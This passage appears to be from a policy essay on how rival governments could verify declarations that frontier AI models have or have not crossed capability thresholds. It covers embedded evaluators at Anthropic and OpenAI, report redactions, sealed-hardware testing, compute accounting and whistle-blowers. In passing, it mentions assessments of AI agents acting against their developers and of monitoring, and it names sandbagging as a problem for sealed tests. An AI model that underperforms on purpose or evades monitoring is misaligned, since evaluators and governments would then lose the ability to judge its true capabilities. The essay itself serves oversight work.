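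METR ran a limited version of this kind of check in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. METR was assessing the risk that agents would act against their developers, so it did not establish whether any model had reached a weapons threshold. But the exercise shows that four competing companies were willing to let the same outsider examine models they hadn't released.

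On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and his company pledged to admit them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have carried out their pledges differently.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

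Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its findings on the subject where a rival government might most want an independent opinion.

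OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months, "with scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

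Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The published terms support this, since OpenAI decides with each assessor what that assessor needs to see. An evaluator who may inspect only named models can vouch for those models but cannot confirm that no others exist. Apollo did obtain the right to explain its limits in public, which would at least let readers see what it does not know. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists rules on cooling-off periods, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

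Both companies choose their evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though ETV Bharat reports that developers give it free use of their models. It could still lose that access if it became unwelcome. A foreign government would also worry that an evaluator independent of Anthropic might not be independent of the United States. China might reasonably ask for an evaluator of its own, but neither Anthropic nor the US government is likely to give one access.

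A legal duty to hire an outside auditor would at least stop a company from ending the checks at will. Illinois will require a yearly audit once that part of its law takes effect. OpenAI ties its pilot to a voluntary accord with the White House, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures will not learn whether its tests were hard enough. Yearly audits are also slow for checking a declaration. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the review.

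### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing so far to an inspection of a frontier developer is METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates from 12 August to 29 October. The work began before the September pledges, under a separate agreement.

According to the report's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw measurements from successive stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. The data covered three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. METR therefore saw results from the newest model within weeks of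 its training.

METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow", and Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. METR worked with code names that Anthropic had chosen to share, and understood that the company used different names internally. This hardly matters for an estimate of research speed, but to check a claim that no model had reached a given level, inspectors would need a way to match every name to a file and every large training run to a name.

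METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted information, according to the German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

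Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

Outsiders therefore can't confirm several of the main findings. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but readers can't recalculate that share from the published evidence. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's view that nothing obvious would slow progress in the next year. Seeing the evidence might not settle these questions, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

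In the earlier exercise with four companies, by contrast, METR found no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. This may be because a company can show how it monitors its agents without revealing much about how it builds better ones, whereas explaining faster progress comes close to revealing the method itself. Findings about AI research may therefore be harder to check in public than findings about other dangers.

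A home government can check more than the public can, because it can compel disclosure. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. The US government could then base a declaration on all 100 pages, but the Chinese government would still have only the redacted version and US assurances.

### Tests on protected hardware

Engineers have proposed a way to test a model without letting either side see the other's secrets. Both governments examine the computers and software, then seal them. The declaring state loads its model and the rival loads its test questions, both encrypted. The machine decrypts them internally, runs the tests, releases a result in an agreed form, such as "fewer than 20 of 100 tasks completed", and erases everything else.

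The most thorough study of whether such checks could work is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They propose fitting data centres with simple, single-purpose verification hardware and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where private computations could run. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within five years with a serious effort. They expect rules on AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify even then.

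Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by RAND, an American research organisation. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features in AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others rely on people, including whistle-blowers. The researchers caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. A state that wanted to rely on protected hardware in 2030 would have to start building it soon.

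Both studies concern compliance with rules about large-scale computing, such as whether a data centre ran a forbidden training job. A threshold declaration is about what the finished model can do, which inspectors can't determine from the hardware alone. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems in evaluating models. Sealing the test makes that problem worse, because testers usually improve their results by reading the model's failed attempts and trying again. If they see only a score, they can't tell whether the model lacks an ability, refused, or misread the instructions.

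The state could also load a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Digital fingerprints would partly address this. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Monitoring devices could record the fingerprints of models running in the state's data centres, and inspectors could compare them with the fingerprint of the model tested. But even a little further training changes the fingerprint, so the state would have to resubmit its models after each update. The method also would not cover data centres without monitoring devices.

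### Accounting for chips and training runs

Inspectors could look for hidden models by checking whether a state's chips did more work than its declared models required. They would need an inventory of chips, records of electricity use and logs of large training runs.

Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and typically gets 40% of that speed in training. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips could perform

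100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the declared training runs used 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would ask about the remaining 6 × 10²⁵, which is six times the amount at which the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The difference could be innocent, since companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments. To show this, the state would need records of what each group of chips was doing.

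A state might not have to open all its logs to a rival. It could seal them, give the rival their digital fingerprints, and then open only those the rival picked at random. If 10 of 1,000 logs were false, opening 100 would expose at least one false log about 65% of the time. Most of the state's research would stay private, but the rival could miss every false log, or could draw a log that the state badly wanted to keep secret.

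Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, but Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss. They also allow for rapid gains in efficiency. If developers needed a third as much computing each year for the same result, a result that first took 10²⁶ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and inspectors would have to find these smaller runs.

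Accounting can also miss a model that crosses a level without a large training run. A developer may give an existing model a short period of specialised training or better tools, and the declaration could then be false even if the records are complete.

### Whistle-blowers and intelligence

All of these methods work best on sites and models that the inspectors already know about. Employees and spies can reveal ones they don't.

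The chance that someone reveals a hidden model depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and a project with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. However, people don't decide independently, and in a military programme each person's chance of reporting could be far lower than 1%.

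Inspectors could be more likely to detect a false declaration if they spoke to employees alone. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and OpenAI's terms for its assessors provide for discussions with employees. An agreement between governments could also legally protect anyone who reports a false declaration to an international body, though most states would probably call such reporting spying.

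Without a state's permission, intelligence agencies can use satellite images of new data centres and power lines to estimate how much computing power it has. Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods are of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. Stealing a model file would give a rival much stronger evidence, because it could remove the safeguards and test the model for as long as it liked. However, the rival could hardly present the results in a negotiation, and it would then have the dangerous model too.

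Tips can also be wrong or invented, and a state that acts on one may reveal its source. Tips are therefore more useful for deciding where inspectors should look than for proving a declaration false.

### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often fail to agree to limit arms, even when both would save money by doing so. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors also learn things that could help the other side in a war, such as where weapons are and how well they work. If catching cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the states won't reach an agreement, even one that both would have kept. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold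 War.

The argument applies closely to AI. Weapons inspectors can sometimes count missiles without learning how to build them, but someone who checks an AI developer's claims about its research may have to see the methods that make its models better. Reuters' sources, as CNA reports, called this a main point of dispute in the talks on embedded evaluators, since the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. McCandlish gave much the same reason for redacting METR's report. A government will be more careful with a rival than a company is with a friendly American non-profit.

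Inspection could hurt the declaring state in other ways. A rival might learn which data centres to attack, how to get past the safeguards, or that the state is further behind than it had let people believe. An inspector with direct access to a model file might steal it.

Harack and colleagues take the trade-off seriously but are more hopeful, because the access needed to catch a cheat can change. They point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made new agreements possible, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Protected hardware is meant to do the same for AI. Much depends on whether engineers can build equipment that both governments trust, and whether tests run on it can be nearly as good as tests by people with full access.

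### Whether a yes-or-no answer helps

A threshold declaration still faces the trade-off, even though its answer discloses very little, because secrets are at risk during the check. If Chinese inspectors spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and then reported only the word "no", they would still remember what they had seen.

The short answer helps when someone other than the rival does the checking. An evaluator that both governments trusted could see everything and tell each of them only "yes" or "no". But the fewer details the evaluator publishes, the more everyone has to trust it. METR published far more than one word and still warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A bare "no" from the same investigation would have protected Anthropic better but been less persuasive to a suspicious government.

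Protected hardware would avoid the need for such an evaluator, but even one-word answers leak information if a rival can ask for enough of them. If the rival could move the threshold each time, each answer could halve the range of possible scores for a model, so ten answers could pick out one score from 1,024. The governments would therefore have to agree on the threshold beforehand and limit the number of tests, which would make it harder to investigate a suspicious result.

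A declaration that a system has reached a level is easier to check than a declaration that none has. The state can demonstrate the ability on a few tasks and keep everything else private. Checking conflicts most with secrecy when a state declares that none has, because inspectors can't rule out a hidden model by looking only at what the state is willing to show.

### What combinations of methods could establish

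Each row of the table adds a method to those above it, and assumes that the state cooperates.

| Methods | "This model has" | "This model has not" | "None has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's tests of released models | Good evidence if the model succeeds | Weak, but better for open-weight models | Almost no evidence |
| Joint testing by government institutes | Strong | Fairly good for models the state submits | Very little |
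| Embedded evaluators with broad access | Strong, including for internal models | Good, if they have time and can see failed attempts | Some evidence for that company, up to the date of the check |
| Protected hardware and training accounts, perhaps within five years | Strong, with less disclosure | Good, if sealed tests bring out the model's full ability | Fairly good for large runs in monitored data centres |
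| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | May reveal a crossing the state kept quiet | May expose a rigged test | Makes hiding a model riskier, but can't prove that none exists |

With existing tools, two rival governments could verify fairly well that a released model has crossed a level, and moderately well that it has not. The governments could extend these checks to internal models at the main developers if the companies admitted evaluators both governments trusted. To make a declaration that none of a country's civilian AI systems has crossed a level believable, they would also need verification hardware and accounts of computing use, which are still years away.

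Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is hiding a model above the level, and uses three methods that would each find such a model 60% of the time. If the methods fail independently and none finds a model, the estimate falls to about 1.6%. But if any such model would be on a closed military network that none of the methods can reach, finding nothing should leave the estimate at 20%.
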